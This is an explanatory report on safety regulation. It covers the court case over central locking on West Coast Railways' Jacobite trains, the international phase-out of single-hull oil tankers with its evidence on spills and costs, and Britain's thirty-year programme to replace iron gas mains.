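West Coast applied for a new exemption in April 2021. ORR asked more than once for a proper risk assessment. It refused the application on 31 January 2023 and confirmed the refusal on 16 March. The company then sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. Mrs Justice Thornton rejected all five of the company's grounds on 22 December 2023.

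West Coast's first ground was that ORR had misunderstood the 1999 Regulations, either by reading them as a time limit for fitting the locks or by using them to phase out old carriages and regulate windows. West Coast also argued that the ban did not apply to its trains, because stewards opened the doors and so passengers did not "use" them. The judge held that passengers use a door when they get on or off through it. The ban covers all rolling stock, including heritage trains, even though commuter trains had prompted it. ORR's 2014 proposal did not bind it, because it was free to change its approach as safety standards developed.

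West Coast's second ground was that ORR had made up its mind in advance. A public body may adopt a policy so precise that it is almost a rule, provided it still listens to each applicant. ORR's policy strongly favoured central locking but allowed for exceptional cases beyond the examples it gave. ORR's letters also showed that it had considered West Coast's evidence, even though the application was incomplete.

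Much of the judgment deals with the fourth ground, property rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions but lets the state control their use in the general interest. Both sides agreed that the refusal interfered with West Coast's possessions and that passenger safety was a legitimate reason for the interference. They disagreed about whether ORR had struck a fair balance.

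West Coast argued that ORR had to justify the interference and had failed to, because ORR had never shown that bolts were less safe. The judge held that an operator asking for an exemption must satisfy the regulator that its system is safe, since the operator has the data about its own trains, and that West Coast had not done so. She did not have to settle the technical dispute, although she thought it common sense that one person locking every door from a central point was generally safer.

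This burden is heavier than the one in the Edwards test, because West Coast could not use the expense to justify a shortfall in safety.

On the other side of the balance, West Coast said that fitting the locks would cost £7 million, about seven times its average annual profit, and might put it out of business. The judge found the figure unproven. Much of the increase from £3 million seemed to be lost revenue, which the company could avoid by doing the work in winter, when the Jacobite does not run. She calculated that adding £10 to the Jacobite's fare would raise about £1 million a year.

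This was a rise of about 21% on the average return fare of £46.58, and her calculation assumes that it would not put off any passengers. She had some grounds for this, because she had heard that West Coast had a monopoly on the service and that its customers were not very sensitive to price. On her figures, the extra fares from the Jacobite alone would pay for 130 carriages in about four years.

She agreed with ORR that safety requirements cannot depend on what an operator can afford. But affordability was still relevant to property rights, because the court had to consider how severely the refusal would affect the company. ORR had addressed this by offering operators who were short of money more time to fit the locks, which made the refusal much easier to defend. If ORR had demanded that every carriage have central locking by the following month, the decision might have been closer.

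Other operators had already accepted such programmes. Locomotive Services, a rival heritage company, started fitting central locking in 2017 and took six years, on a timetable agreed with ORR. Its managing director told the court that the locks were a major expense, which the company passed on in its fares, and that West Coast could run more cheaply by refusing to fit them. The judge counted this against West Coast, which was being asked to do no more than its smaller competitors had done. More generally, each exemption renewed for an operator that has not complied penalises those that have, and gives them a reason to wait next time.

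The judge also relied on ORR's cost assessment, noting that equipping a day's trains would cost well under the value of preventing a fatality. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, because West Coast would certainly have to pay, but nobody had shown that the locks would save a life. It probably didn't affect the result, because West Coast had not proved that its own system was safe enough.

The third ground was that ORR had ignored relevant facts, including the danger of trapping passengers and the £19.3 million a year that West Coast said the Jacobite brought to the Scottish economy. The judge said that a company that chose not to supply the evidence its regulator required could not complain that the regulator had overlooked what it sent instead. In any case, ORR knew about these points from the application and correspondence. The fifth ground, that the refusal was irrational, failed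 for much the same reasons as the property argument.

### The Jacobite since 2023

West Coast kept running during the dispute under a series of short exemptions. On 9 June 2023, after a whistle-blower's tip, ORR inspectors travelled on the Jacobite unannounced and found the company breaking the conditions of its exemption. ORR stopped the train for a day. A second unannounced inspection in July led to another suspension, and on 19 July ORR withdrew the exemption. ORR's *Certificate of Exemption* (2023), issued the same day, let West Coast use its carriages elsewhere while the court case continued but barred them from the line between Fort William and Mallaig. The company retrained its staff and rewrote its instructions, and in August ORR was satisfied with the changes.

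The judge did not consider these inspections because they took place after the decision West Coast was challenging. They are still better evidence about the bolts than the two earlier incidents. The exemption depended on stewards following a procedure, and inspectors found problems on two visits about five weeks apart.

West Coast's last exemption began on 1 December 2023 and was due to end on 29 February 2024. According to Steam Railway (2024), ORR could revoke it early if the company lost in court. ORR revoked it in January 2024, and all the carriages with steward-operated bolts had to leave the main line.

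In March West Coast suspended the Jacobite while it waited for a decision on another application. Railnews' *Rail Regulator defends decision to force Jacobite suspension* (2024) reported that West Coast's commercial manager, James Shuttleworth, apologised to customers and appealed to ORR to reconsider. In a reply published by the news site RailAdvent, ORR said that operators had known the position for years. It was disappointed that West Coast had sold tickets without being sure of an exemption and had made no contingency plans.

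West Coast also had air-conditioned carriages from the 1970s that already had central locking, and it used them for most of the Jacobite's trains in 2024 and 2025 (Trains, *Britain's famous 'Harry Potter' train threatened again*, 2026). Passengers liked these carriages less, and a steam locomotive cannot supply the electricity they need. Shuttleworth told Dartford that the company had to add a 120-ton diesel locomotive to the back of the train and was losing money (*Hogwarts Express train risks being derailed AGAIN over health and safety rules*, 2026).

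By late February 2026 West Coast had given way and agreed to fit central locking to the Jacobite's Mark 1 carriages, according to an ORR update of 23 February relayed in a travel forum thread, *The Jacobite steam train Fort William to Mallaig 2026* (2026). On 13 April the company announced in *The Jacobite 2026 Season Update* (2026) that it would fit the locks to every Mark 1 carriage it used on the main line. It had not yet agreed a timetable with ORR, and it delayed the start of the season. Shuttleworth said he was also seeking an exemption to run the carriages without the locks that summer.

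Waiting does not seem to have made the work cheaper. Dartford puts the likely cost at more than £5 million for 120 carriages, or at least £41,000 each, compared with West Coast's own estimate of £30,000 in 2021. Earlier in 2026 the company had estimated £7 million for the same number, according to The Independent's *The real-life Hogwarts Express steam train at risk of cuts* (2026). Some of these totals may include lost revenue, so they are not strictly comparable.

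Shuttleworth pointed out that other companies had been allowed two years to equip a dozen carriages. At that pace, his fleet of 120 would take twenty years, and he did not expect to be allowed that long. But ORR had written to West Coast almost seven years earlier. If the company had equipped twenty carriages each winter from then on, it would have finished by the spring of 2025.

The Jacobite returned on 1 June 2026, with daily trains planned until 23 October, according to European Rail Timetable's *Newslines June 8, 2026* (2026). It is not clear whether it ran with newly locked Mark 1 carriages, with unlocked ones under a fresh exemption, or with the 1970s carriages again. At the end of April, ORR's register showed no regulation 5 exemption for West Coast and only one for any operator, the North Yorkshire Moors Railway. ORR's *SRPS Railtours RSR 1999 Regulation 5 exemption certificate*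 (2025) shows that SRPS Railtours, a Scottish charter operator, received an exemption in February 2025. SRPS was no longer on the register by then, probably because it had finished fitting its locks.

West Coast Railways has since advertised a 2027 season starting on 5 April on its website, *UK's Leading Special Trains Operator*. Any Mark 1 carriage it uses for those trains will need either central locking or a new exemption.

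## The international phase-out of single-hull oil tankers

Single-hull oil tankers have only one layer of plating between their cargo and the sea. Governments needed to agree on retirement dates for them because a tanker may load in one country and unload in another, and it often flies the flag of a third. Britain, by contrast, could ban slam-door carriages by itself because they ran only on its own railway. Governments agreed on the tanker dates through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, under its pollution convention, MARPOL.

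Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) set the first retirement dates for single-hull oil tankers in 1992. They brought the dates forward in 2001 and 2003, each time after a large spill off the coast of Europe. The United States and the European Union also set their own dates for tankers using their ports.

### What a second hull does

A double-hull tanker has an outer and an inner layer of plating with a space between them. According to Clear Seas, a Canadian research centre, the space holds only ballast water, which helps keep the ship stable. When the tanker runs aground or another ship hits it, the outer plating may tear while the inner plating holds. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, reports that double hulls have prevented pollution in a number of accidents but do not prevent accidents from happening.

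On a single-hull tanker, a hole in the bottom opens the cargo tank directly to the sea. Oil then flows out if the pressure inside the tank is greater than the pressure outside. The crew can prevent this by loading less oil, a method called hydrostatically balanced loading. Ignoring any gas pressure in the tank, the condition is:

density of oil × depth of oil < density of seawater × depth of the tank bottom below the surface

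If the bottom of a tank is 20 metres below the surface, and the seawater has a density of 1,025 kg/m³ and the oil 850 kg/m³, the oil can be up to about 24 metres deep without flowing out through a hole in the bottom. Seawater will flow in instead. Limiting the depth of the oil in this way requires little or no building work, but the ship carries less cargo. It also protects less well against a hole in the side near the waterline, where the pressure of the sea is lower.

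Double hulls are less useful when a tanker sinks or breaks up. Oil & Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Officer Training Key Tanker Safety Issues* (1990) reported that the Tanker Advisory Center in New York attributed half the oil spilled in 1988–89 to loaded tankers that sank after an explosion or fire, or in bad weather. The center did not have enough information to judge whether double hulls would have saved those tankers. It thought double hulls could have prevented or reduced the spills that made up the other half.

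The second hull also creates new hazards. The Motorship's *Are two hulls better than one?* warns that the cargo stays warm, which may speed up corrosion, and that gas can seep into the space between the hulls and explode.

Some early double-hull tankers were badly designed. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review of the American rules, found that ships whose cargo tanks stretched the full width of the hull would spill about twice as much oil on average as those with a lengthwise dividing wall. In the most extreme accidents, they would do worse than single-hull tankers. Four of the nineteen double-hull designs in the study, all with these wide tanks, could become unstable during loading or unloading. More than half of the double-hull tankers below 160,000 tons deadweight (carrying capacity) had such tanks. These ships complied with the rules then in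 force, which regulators had written for single hulls.

### The American Act and the first MARPOL dates

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990. The Act barred plain single-hull tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more from US waters from 2010. Tankers with a double bottom or double sides could continue until 2015, depending on their age. As early as 2000, plain single-hull tankers of roughly 80,000 to 105,000 tons deadweight could no longer trade to the United States once they were more than 23 years old.

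Until 2015, the Act allowed single-hull tankers past their age limits to keep delivering oil to the United States if they unloaded at an offshore deepwater port or pumped their cargo into smaller vessels at sea. The National Research Council concluded that this exemption, combined with hydrostatically balanced loading, had "virtually nullified" the age limits for single-hull tankers of 150,000 tons or more.

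Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, an owner whose tanker was too old for American ports did not have to scrap it and could use it on other routes. A national ban could therefore simply move the risk of a spill to another coast.

*OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008) reports that the United States proposed in November 1990 that IMO adopt similar rules. IMO amended MARPOL in 1992 to require double hulls or an approved alternative on tankers of 5,000 tons deadweight or more ordered after 6 July 1993. From 1995, a second rule required owners to convert or retire each existing ship by the time it was 30 years old. Ships of the oldest designs could run beyond the age of 25 only if the owner added protective spaces around the cargo or used hydrostatically balanced loading.

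The mandatory retirement age of 30 ended grandfathering for single-hull tankers, but the National Research Council expected owners to scrap many tankers before that age anyway, as they had in the past. It also calculated that the last single-hull ships could remain in international trade until 2023.

### Erika, Prestige and the later dates

The tanker Erika sank off the French coast in December 1999. French and Maltese investigators found that age, corrosion, insufficient maintenance and inadequate surveys had all contributed to its structural failure, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. A double hull is designed to contain oil after an impact, so it would not have directly addressed any of these causes. An earlier retirement date would at least remove old ships, including some badly maintained ones.

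IMO adopted a faster schedule in April 2001, and it came into force on 1 September 2002. IMO's *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978* divides existing tankers into three categories. The first two differ mainly in whether a ship has protectively located ballast tanks. These hold only water and sit where a collision or grounding is most likely to damage the ship, so they give some of the protection of a double hull.

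| Category | Ships covered | Final date set in 2001 | Final date set in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large tankers without protectively located ballast tanks | 2007 | 2005 |
| 2 | Large tankers with protectively located ballast tanks | 2015 | 2010 |
| 3 | Tankers of 5,000 tons deadweight or more that are too small for categories 1 and 2 | 2015 | 2010 |

"Large" means at least 20,000 tons deadweight for tankers carrying crude oil, fuel oil, heavy diesel oil or lubricating oil, and at least 30,000 tons for those carrying other oils. The final dates apply to the youngest ships in each category. Under the 2001 schedule, tankers delivered in 1973 or earlier had to leave service in 2003, and those delivered later followed year by year. Each ship's deadline fell on the anniversary of its delivery.

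Two months after this schedule came into force, the single-hull tanker Prestige sank off northern Spain carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. *Post-Prestige* (2003), by the shipowners' insurer Steamship Mutual, describes the response. Spain banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oils from its ports from 1 January 2003, with fines of up to €3 million, and France and Portugal apparently did the same. EU transport ministers then agreed on cut-off dates of 2005 for large tankers without protectively located ballast tanks and 2010 for those with them.

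The EU's fifteen member states took their proposals to IMO in April 2003. At a July meeting, other governments accepted 2005 for category 1 and largely supported 2010 for the rest, but some worried about retiring ships that would be less than 20 years old in 2010. One suggestion was to let such ships continue until 2015 or a set age if they passed an inspection. Steamship Mutual's *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003) records that the EU adopted its own rule a week later, largely as first proposed and without the changes discussed at the meeting. The rule took effect on 21 October, according to MarineLink's *EU Adopts Accelerated Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tankers* (2003).

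IMO had to hold an extra session on 1 and 4 December, where it recorded that its members adopted the new dates by consensus. *Resolution MEPC.111(50)* (2003) brought the dates into force on 5 April 2005. The EU's decision to act alone probably helped bring about the agreement. Without it, shipowners would have faced one timetable in Europe and a slower one almost everywhere else, and tankers barred from Europe would have moved to countries with the slower one.

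### One tanker under each schedule

The table shows when an example tanker would have had to stop trading under each set of rules. The tanker is a category 2 ship of 100,000 tons deadweight, delivered in June 1989, with neither a double bottom nor double sides.

| Schedule | Deadline for this ship | Age at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 2010 for US ports; 2015 if it unloads offshore | 20, or up to 26 offshore |
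| MARPOL, 1992 | 2019 | 30 |
| MARPOL, 2001 | 2015 | 26 |
| EU rule, 2003 | 2010, for EU ports | 20 or 21 |
| MARPOL, December 2003 | 2010 | 21 |
| The same, with the longest extension | 2014 | 25 |

Anyone who bought this ship in 1995 could have expected up to 24 more years of international trade. By the end of 2003, they could count on only 15 years from the date of purchase. They still had more than six years' notice of the final deadline, more than British train operators had of their deadline for slam doors.

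Owners of category 1 ships had much less time. Under the 1992 rules, a tanker delivered in 1981 could have run until 2011 if it had the required changes made at age 25. The 2001 schedule moved that deadline to 2007, and the December 2003 decision moved it to 5 April 2005, just sixteen months away.

### Why the dates were staged

IMO staged the retirement by age mainly because the world's shipyards could not replace or convert every tanker at once. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* says that trying to do so would have caused "immense disruption to world trade and industry".

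The National Research Council counted about 3,000 single-hull tankers in world trade in 1998, with a combined capacity of 280 million deadweight tons. It thought shipyards at the time had more than enough capacity to meet the demand for new tankers, but this was under the 1992 schedule, which spread the orders over nearly three decades. The bigger obstacle then was that freight rates were too low to cover the full cost of building and running a double-hull ship. The Council expected rates to rise during the changeover and attract enough capital to pay for it.

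The 2003 revision made the schedule much tighter. Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* (2004) quotes the analyst Magnus Fyhr, who expected 29.6 million tons deadweight, or 13% of the world's tanker fleet, to leave service in 2005 alone. More than half of that tonnage was due to the new date for category 1. He expected about 40% of the fleet to be gone by 2010.

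The revision also made the deadlines less staggered. In 2001 IMO had set a separate deadline for each delivery year of category 2 and 3 tankers delivered between 1984 and 1989. The new schedule set 2010 as the deadline for all such tankers delivered in 1984 or later. This increased the risk of a rush to order new ships and to find breakers' yards for the old ones. IMO's members anticipated the demand for breakers' yards and adopted *Resolution MEPC.113(50)* (2003), on ship recycling, on the same day as the revision.

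The phase-out was particularly difficult for the US domestic fleet because the Jones Act allows only American-built ships with American crews and owners to carry cargo between US ports. Such ships cost much more to build than foreign ones, and the National Research Council expected most of the fleet to reach its retirement dates while still profitable. It feared that owners would not replace the ships, and that the north-eastern states could run short of fuel in a severe winter.

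Staging by age also assumes that older ships are more dangerous. Age and corrosion did weaken the Erika's structure, but Homan and Steiner cite a 1983 study that found older tankers no more prone to accidents than newer ones. Age is probably a fair guide to the risk of hull failure, but a poor one to the risk that the crew will run the ship aground.

### Inspections, extensions and the right to refuse

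The 2001 revision introduced the Condition Assessment Scheme, a special inspection for ageing single-hull tankers. IMO's *Contexte sur les pétroliers à double coque* explains that the scheme checks more strictly and openly that a ship's reported condition is accurate and that surveyors have done their work properly, but sets no higher structural standard than other IMO rules. Inadequate surveys had contributed to the loss of the Erika, so the scheme addressed one cause of that loss more directly than a second hull would.

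Under the 2001 rules, only category 1 ships running beyond 2005 and category 2 ships running beyond 2010 had to pass the assessment. The 2003 revision extended it to every category 2 and 3 tanker aged 15 or more. IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to MARPOL 73/78* records objections from the Bahamas and Panama, two countries with large shipping registers. The Bahamas complained that a one-time inspection was becoming a periodic one that might duplicate existing surveys. Panama doubted there were enough qualified people to do the inspections.

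The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, could also allow a category 2 or 3 tanker that passed to operate past its deadline, until its delivery anniversary in 2015 or until it was 25 years old, whichever came first. In the table, this extension applies to ships with neither a double bottom nor double sides.

| Year of delivery | Deadline set in 2001 | Deadline set in 2003 | Latest date with an extension |
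|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2010 | 2010 | No extension possible |
| 1985 | 2011 | 2010 | No extension possible |
| 1986 | 2012 | 2010 | 2011 |
| 1987 | 2013 | 2010 | 2012 |
| 1988 | 2014 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 1989 | 2015 | 2010 | 2014 |
| 1990 or later | 2015 | 2010 | 2015 |

With an extension, no ship in the table lost more than one year compared with the 2001 schedule, and those delivered in 1990 or later lost no time. Tankers delivered between 1978 and 1983 also kept their 2001 deadlines. So if the flag state granted the extension, the move from 2015 to 2010 affected categories 2 and 3 much less than it appeared to.

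More importantly, the 2003 revision let any port state, meaning a country whose ports a ship visits, refuse category 2 tankers that were operating beyond 2010 because they had passed an assessment. The 2001 rules had allowed these extensions without giving port states any special right to turn the ships away. Flag states have reasons to be lenient, since they earn fees from the ships on their registers and may be far from the coastline a spill would pollute. Countries that did not trust a flag state's judgement could now protect their own ports, although not their coasts from tankers passing on their way elsewhere.

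Flag states could also extend the life of category 2 and 3 tankers that had a double bottom, double sides or a double hull too narrow to meet the full standard. Those in service on 1 July 2001 could run until they were 25, even after 2015. IMO's members considered a 2015 cut-off but rejected it because they had already promised such ships 25 years in the 2001 rules. Port states could refuse them entry only after 2015.

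### The ban on heavy oil

In December 2003 IMO also banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy grades of oil. The ban applied from 5 April 2005 to ships of 5,000 tons deadweight or more, and from 2008 to those between 600 and 5,000 tons. It took effect much sooner than most of the retirement dates because owners could comply by carrying a different cargo.

Much of the argument was about which oils to include. Many governments wanted a definition that covered the cargoes of the Erika, the Prestige and the Nakhodka, another tanker whose spill had been among the most damaging. One option was to define heavy fuel oil as oil with a density above 900 kg/m³ and a viscosity above 180 mm²/s. This would have excluded the Nakhodka's cargo, which had a density of 959 kg/m³ but a viscosity of 137 mm²/s, so IMO changed the definition to include oil that exceeded either limit. For crude oil it used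 density alone, although some exporting countries had asked for a limit of 945 kg/m³ because they feared for their trade.

As an exception to the phase-out, a flag state could let a single-hull tanker of 5,000 tons or more carry crude with a density between 900 and 945 kg/m³ until the ship was 25, if it passed the Condition Assessment Scheme. Smaller tankers could also operate until that age if the flag state judged them fit. Governments could exempt tankers that stayed within one country's waters or were moored there as floating storage. Several delegations objected that a global problem needed a global rule and that regional exemptions would leave some coasts unprotected.

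The heavy-oil ban is separate from the retirement schedule partly because the United States had kept its own retirement dates and was not ready to accept IMO's. The American delegation said it could consider joining the ban if IMO kept the two measures apart, and the final resolution let each country consider them separately.

Fyhr estimated that the ban would affect about 177 vessels. He expected many of the smaller ones to retire early because they were too small for the crude trade and unsuitable for clean products such as petrol. The cargo restriction worked much like a retirement date for these ships.

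### Single-hull tankers since 2010

IMO cites an industry estimate that 820 single-hull tankers still existed in November 2009, including 90 of the largest crude carriers. That was almost three-quarters fewer than the 3,000 counted in 1998, although the two counts may not cover the same types of ship. Many owners would have scrapped their tankers in those eleven years even without a new rule, because large numbers were built during the mid-1970s boom.

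By 2026 the deadlines for tankers of 5,000 tons or more had all passed. Plain single-hull ships had to stop operating by 2015 at the latest. Those with double bottoms or double sides could continue until they were 25 years old. Owners had to order them before the double-hull rule of July 1993, so the last ones probably reached that age around 2020.

Single-hull tankers below 5,000 tons deadweight can still lawfully carry lighter oils, because the retirement schedule never covered ships of that size and the heavy-oil ban does not apply to those cargoes. The exemption that allows single-hull tankers to carry heavy oil within one country's waters has no expiry date.

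It is unclear whether any larger single-hull tankers were still trading unlawfully in 2025 and 2026, for example in fleets that carry oil in breach of sanctions. Any such ship would have been close to thirty years old or older. Port inspections are the most likely way to find these ships, but they would not work well for ships that avoid countries with strict inspectors.

### Did the phase-out reduce spills?

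Tanker spills have fallen a great deal since the 1970s. *Onshore preparedness for hazardous chemical marine vessel accidents* cites research showing that by the late 2000s the number of incidents had fallen to a fifth of its 1970s level. *Conflicts*, an article on oil exploration and water, reports that ships spilled 5.5 million tons between 1970 and 2000, including 1.14 million in the 1990s. The average was about 114,000 tons a year in the 1990s, compared with about 208,000 a year in the rest of the period, which was almost entirely before 1990.

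So the amount spilled had roughly halved before the phase-out removed many ships. Annual totals are also a poor way to judge any single measure. Ten accidents accounted for 73% of the oil spilled in the 1990s, so one more or one fewer large wreck could hide the effect of thousands of new hulls.

Spills from vessels in US waters declined from 1991 to 1995, and no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons. The National Research Council concluded that the hull rules could not have caused this, because the first compulsory retirements came only in 1995 and the final rules for operating single-hull ships until they were retired came in 1996 and 1997. The Council credited other changes, including higher liability for spills, greater awareness among owners of what a spill could cost them, and stricter inspections by ports, charterers and the societies that certify ships. Tankers also accounted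 for only about 10% of the oil spilled from vessels in those years, and barges for about half.

Homan and Steiner, both formerly of the US Coast Guard, tried to separate these explanations using American data for 1976 to 2004. They modelled the number of spills per year, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, its price, and the number and size of tankers. They then added two variables. One was set to 1 from 1991 onwards, to capture the Act's liability and inspection measures. The other was the percentage of the world's tankers that had double hulls.

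For spills of more than 10,000 gallons, the coefficient on the first variable was −0.993. The model uses logarithms, so the effect is:

e^(−0.993) − 1 = −0.63

The estimate implies 63% fewer large spills in a year after the Act than in a comparable year before it, even without double hulls. Each additional percentage point of the fleet with double hulls was associated with about 2% fewer large spills (a coefficient of −0.019). Both results were statistically significant. In quarterly data, the drop after the Act remained, but double hulls had a significant effect only when the count included every spill of more than 1,000 gallons, not just large ones.

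The 63% figure may include the effects of other changes around 1991, such as the industry's own reaction to the Exxon Valdez. The estimate for double hulls is even weaker, because the share of double-hull ships rose steadily from the early 1990s, as other improvements probably did too, and a model with 29 annual observations cannot easily separate their effects. The study also used the world fleet as a stand-in for the ships in American waters, and it included barges in its spill counts but not in its hull figures. Where quarterly data were missing, it spread each annual change over four quarters, which added observations but little information.

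A later study avoids some of these problems by looking at individual accidents. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) analysed pollution incidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. It used tobit regression, which suits quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as spill volume. On average, a double hull reduced spill size by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents.

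This is the best available evidence that double hulls work as intended. Yip and colleagues compared vessels with and without double hulls over the same eight years, so they were less likely to mistake a general improvement in shipping for an effect of the hull. But double-hull ships were also newer on average, and may have had better crews and maintenance. The estimate covers only the size of a spill once an accident has happened, so it would not reflect any extra risks that owners or crews took because they trusted the second hull.

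Together, the studies suggest that double hulls make tanker spills much smaller, but that most of the early improvement in American waters came from other measures. Those measures also took effect faster, because a liability rule applies to every ship from the day it comes into force, while a retirement schedule can take twenty years to reach the last ship.

### Costs and benefits

Estimates of the cost of double hulls varied widely. The US Coast Guard estimated that they would add about $350 million to the cost of transporting petroleum (Maritime Reporter, 1992). Hopkins (1992), in *Oil Spill Reduction and Costs of Ship Design Regulation*, put the extra cost of shipping oil to the United States at $462 million a year or more, depending on the design. The National Research Council estimated that a worldwide double-hull fleet would cost $30 billion more to build and run over twenty years than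 an equivalent single-hull fleet. This came to about 10 cents per barrel, or between 0.5% and 1% of the delivered cost of oil.

Such an increase could be poor value even though drivers would hardly notice it. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, compared the cost of the American requirement with the damage it would prevent. In their most probable scenario, the benefits were only 20% of the costs. Even if double hulls prevented every spill from a collision or grounding, and each gallon would otherwise have done as much damage as a gallon spilled from the Exxon Valdez, the benefits would still be less than half the costs.

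This can be reconciled with an earlier National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs, which ranked the double hull among the best for cost-effectiveness, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991). The study compared designs with one another, so even the best could have cost more than the damage it prevented. The Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) warned that its data had many limitations and that benefits were even harder to estimate than costs.

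Brown and Savage's result depends on the value placed on a clean coast, which is harder to agree on than the value of preventing a fatality. In the most favourable scenario, valuing the damage at more than twice the Exxon Valdez figure could reverse their conclusion. In the most probable scenario, the value would have to be about five times their central estimate. Other measures might also have prevented more spills for the same money. Insurance statistics cited in *Conflicts* attribute about 80% of tanker accidents that cause spills to human error, which suggests that better training and navigation equipment deserved at least as much attention.

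These studies mostly concern the extra cost of a double hull. A retirement date adds the cost of replacing ships early. Suppose a new tanker costs $60 million and the owner could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money. Buying it five years early costs:

$60 million × (1 − 1/1.05⁵) = $13 million

The deadline set in 2003 for the tanker delivered in 1989 was 2010, five years earlier than the one set in 2001. If its flag state extended its life to 2014, its owner would have to replace it only one year early, and the cost would fall to about $2.9 million. Most of the benefit of early retirement would also be lost, because the single-hull ship would keep trading for four of those five years with countries that still admitted it.

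## Britain's thirty-year programme to replace iron gas mains

In 2001 Britain's gas network was about 275,000 kilometres long, and about 115,000 kilometres of it was still iron. Most of the iron was in mains, the pipes that run under streets and feed the smaller service pipes to each building. Surveyors can inspect a tanker in dock, but a gas company has to dig up a main to check its condition. HSE and Transco, the company that owned most of the network, therefore had to set a retirement date for pipes whose condition they mostly did not know.

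### How iron mains fail

Cast iron is brittle, so traffic, ground movement and cold weather can crack a cast-iron main, which then releases a large amount of gas at once. Spun iron, a type of cast iron, fails the same way. Manufacturers introduced ductile iron in the 1960s because it is more flexible, but it corrodes. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Proposals for amendments to the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996* (2002), the corroded metal can form a plug in the pipe wall, which then blows out without warning.

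Escaped gas spreads through the soil. Over open ground most of it reaches the air, but paving or frost can seal the surface, and the gas can then seep into a cellar or under a floor. Frost therefore adds to the danger in winter. An explosion also needs a source of ignition, such as a cigarette or faulty wiring. HSE treated a main as "at risk" if it lay within 30 metres of a building, because gas from a more distant break was unlikely to cause an explosion indoors.

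At-risk iron mains failed about 23,000 times a year. About 600 of these failures let gas collect inside a building, and three or four led to a fire or explosion that injured someone or damaged property. One or two people died in an average year, but 17 of the 27 people killed over about fifteen years died in three explosions: eight at Putney and five at Rutherglen in 1985, and four at Larkhall in Scotland in 1999.

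### Larkhall and the end of ranking by risk alone

In September 2000, after investigating the Larkhall explosion, HSE agreed with Transco that the company would replace all its medium-pressure ductile iron mains within 30 metres of buildings by December 2002. HSE backed this with an improvement notice, a legal order to put something right by a set date. HSE expected the work to cover 2,300 kilometres. Its *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031* gives the eventual deadline as 30 April 2003 and the length as more than 2,800 kilometres. An operator that finds more of this pipe today has at most twelve months to take it out of use.

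HSE also reviewed the much larger stock of low-pressure and cast-iron mains. The industry had been replacing these since 1977, after a series of severe explosions the previous winter. It used a points system to identify the most dangerous mains and replace them first. By 2001 it had replaced 61,000 kilometres, and serious incidents had fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to three or four a year.

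This success weakened the case for continuing. Transco's method was to calculate how much replacement would keep safety at its existing level, and HSE thought this might soon be only a few hundred kilometres a year. Replacement had already slowed from a long-run average of 2,650 kilometres a year to 1,840, and at that rate the job would take another 51 years.

HSE rejected this approach because it did not account for the possibility that many pipes would wear out at the same time. Fractures in cast-iron mains had risen from about 13 per 100 kilometres in 1977 to 14.5 in 1999, even though the industry had been removing the worst pipes. HSE thought parts of the network could reach the end of their reliable life within 20 or 30 years. If that happened in winter, Transco might have to cut off whole districts and dig up busy roads in a hurry, which would put its workers in more danger. Reconnecting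 3,000 customers safely would take at least two weeks, and some might try to relight their own boilers in the meantime.

HSE compared three timetables for the 91,000 kilometres of at-risk mains then on record.

| Length of programme | Highest yearly rate | Cost in present value | HSE's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 4,300 km | £7.3 billion | Not practically achievable |
| 30 years | 3,580 km | £6.5 billion | Practicable |
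| 35 years | 2,650 km | £5.8 billion | The least that would satisfy the 1974 Act |

HSE chose 30 years mainly because Transco had once replaced 3,300 kilometres of mains in a year and the public had tolerated the roadworks. HSE announced the programme in September 2001, and it began in 2002. Ofgem, which regulates gas network charges, agreed to let Transco recover the cost from customers.

### What the extra speed cost

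HSE estimated that finishing in 30 years instead of 35 would cost an extra £650 million and prevent about four incidents, or roughly £160 million for each one. At the death rate of the previous fifteen years (27 deaths in 60 incidents), four incidents would kill 1.8 people:

£650 million ÷ 1.8 = £361 million for each death avoided

This is more than 300 times the £1.14 million that officials then used for road safety, and far above any factor HSE has suggested for gross disproportion. The cup-and-cone device for slam-door trains is cheap by comparison.

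HSE's case rested instead on the danger of sudden deterioration. It called the faster timetable's extra cost of £650 million "essentially an insurance premium". An emergency programme to replace 27,000 kilometres in two years would cost £12.1 billion. In present value, that is £3.8 billion if the emergency happened 20 years later and £2.8 billion if it happened after 25. On those figures, the premium was worth paying if the faster timetable had at least a 17% to 23% chance of avoiding the emergency altogether (£650 million divided by each present value). If it only made the emergency smaller, HSE put the saving at £1.3 billion, and the chance would have to be at least 50%.

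HSE did not estimate the chance and said it could not quantify the risk accurately, so the decision was a judgement about how cautious to be. It was easier to defend because the mains would have to be replaced eventually, but one in five is a high chance to assume for a kind of failure that Britain had not yet experienced.

### Legal cover for pipes awaiting replacement

Regulation 13 of the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 created a legal problem for the programme. It requires an operator to keep its pipeline in an efficient state, in efficient working order and in good repair. The duty is absolute, with only a narrow defence where someone else caused the breach. So if an iron main broke in year twelve, Transco could face prosecution even though HSE had agreed that the pipe could be replaced later.

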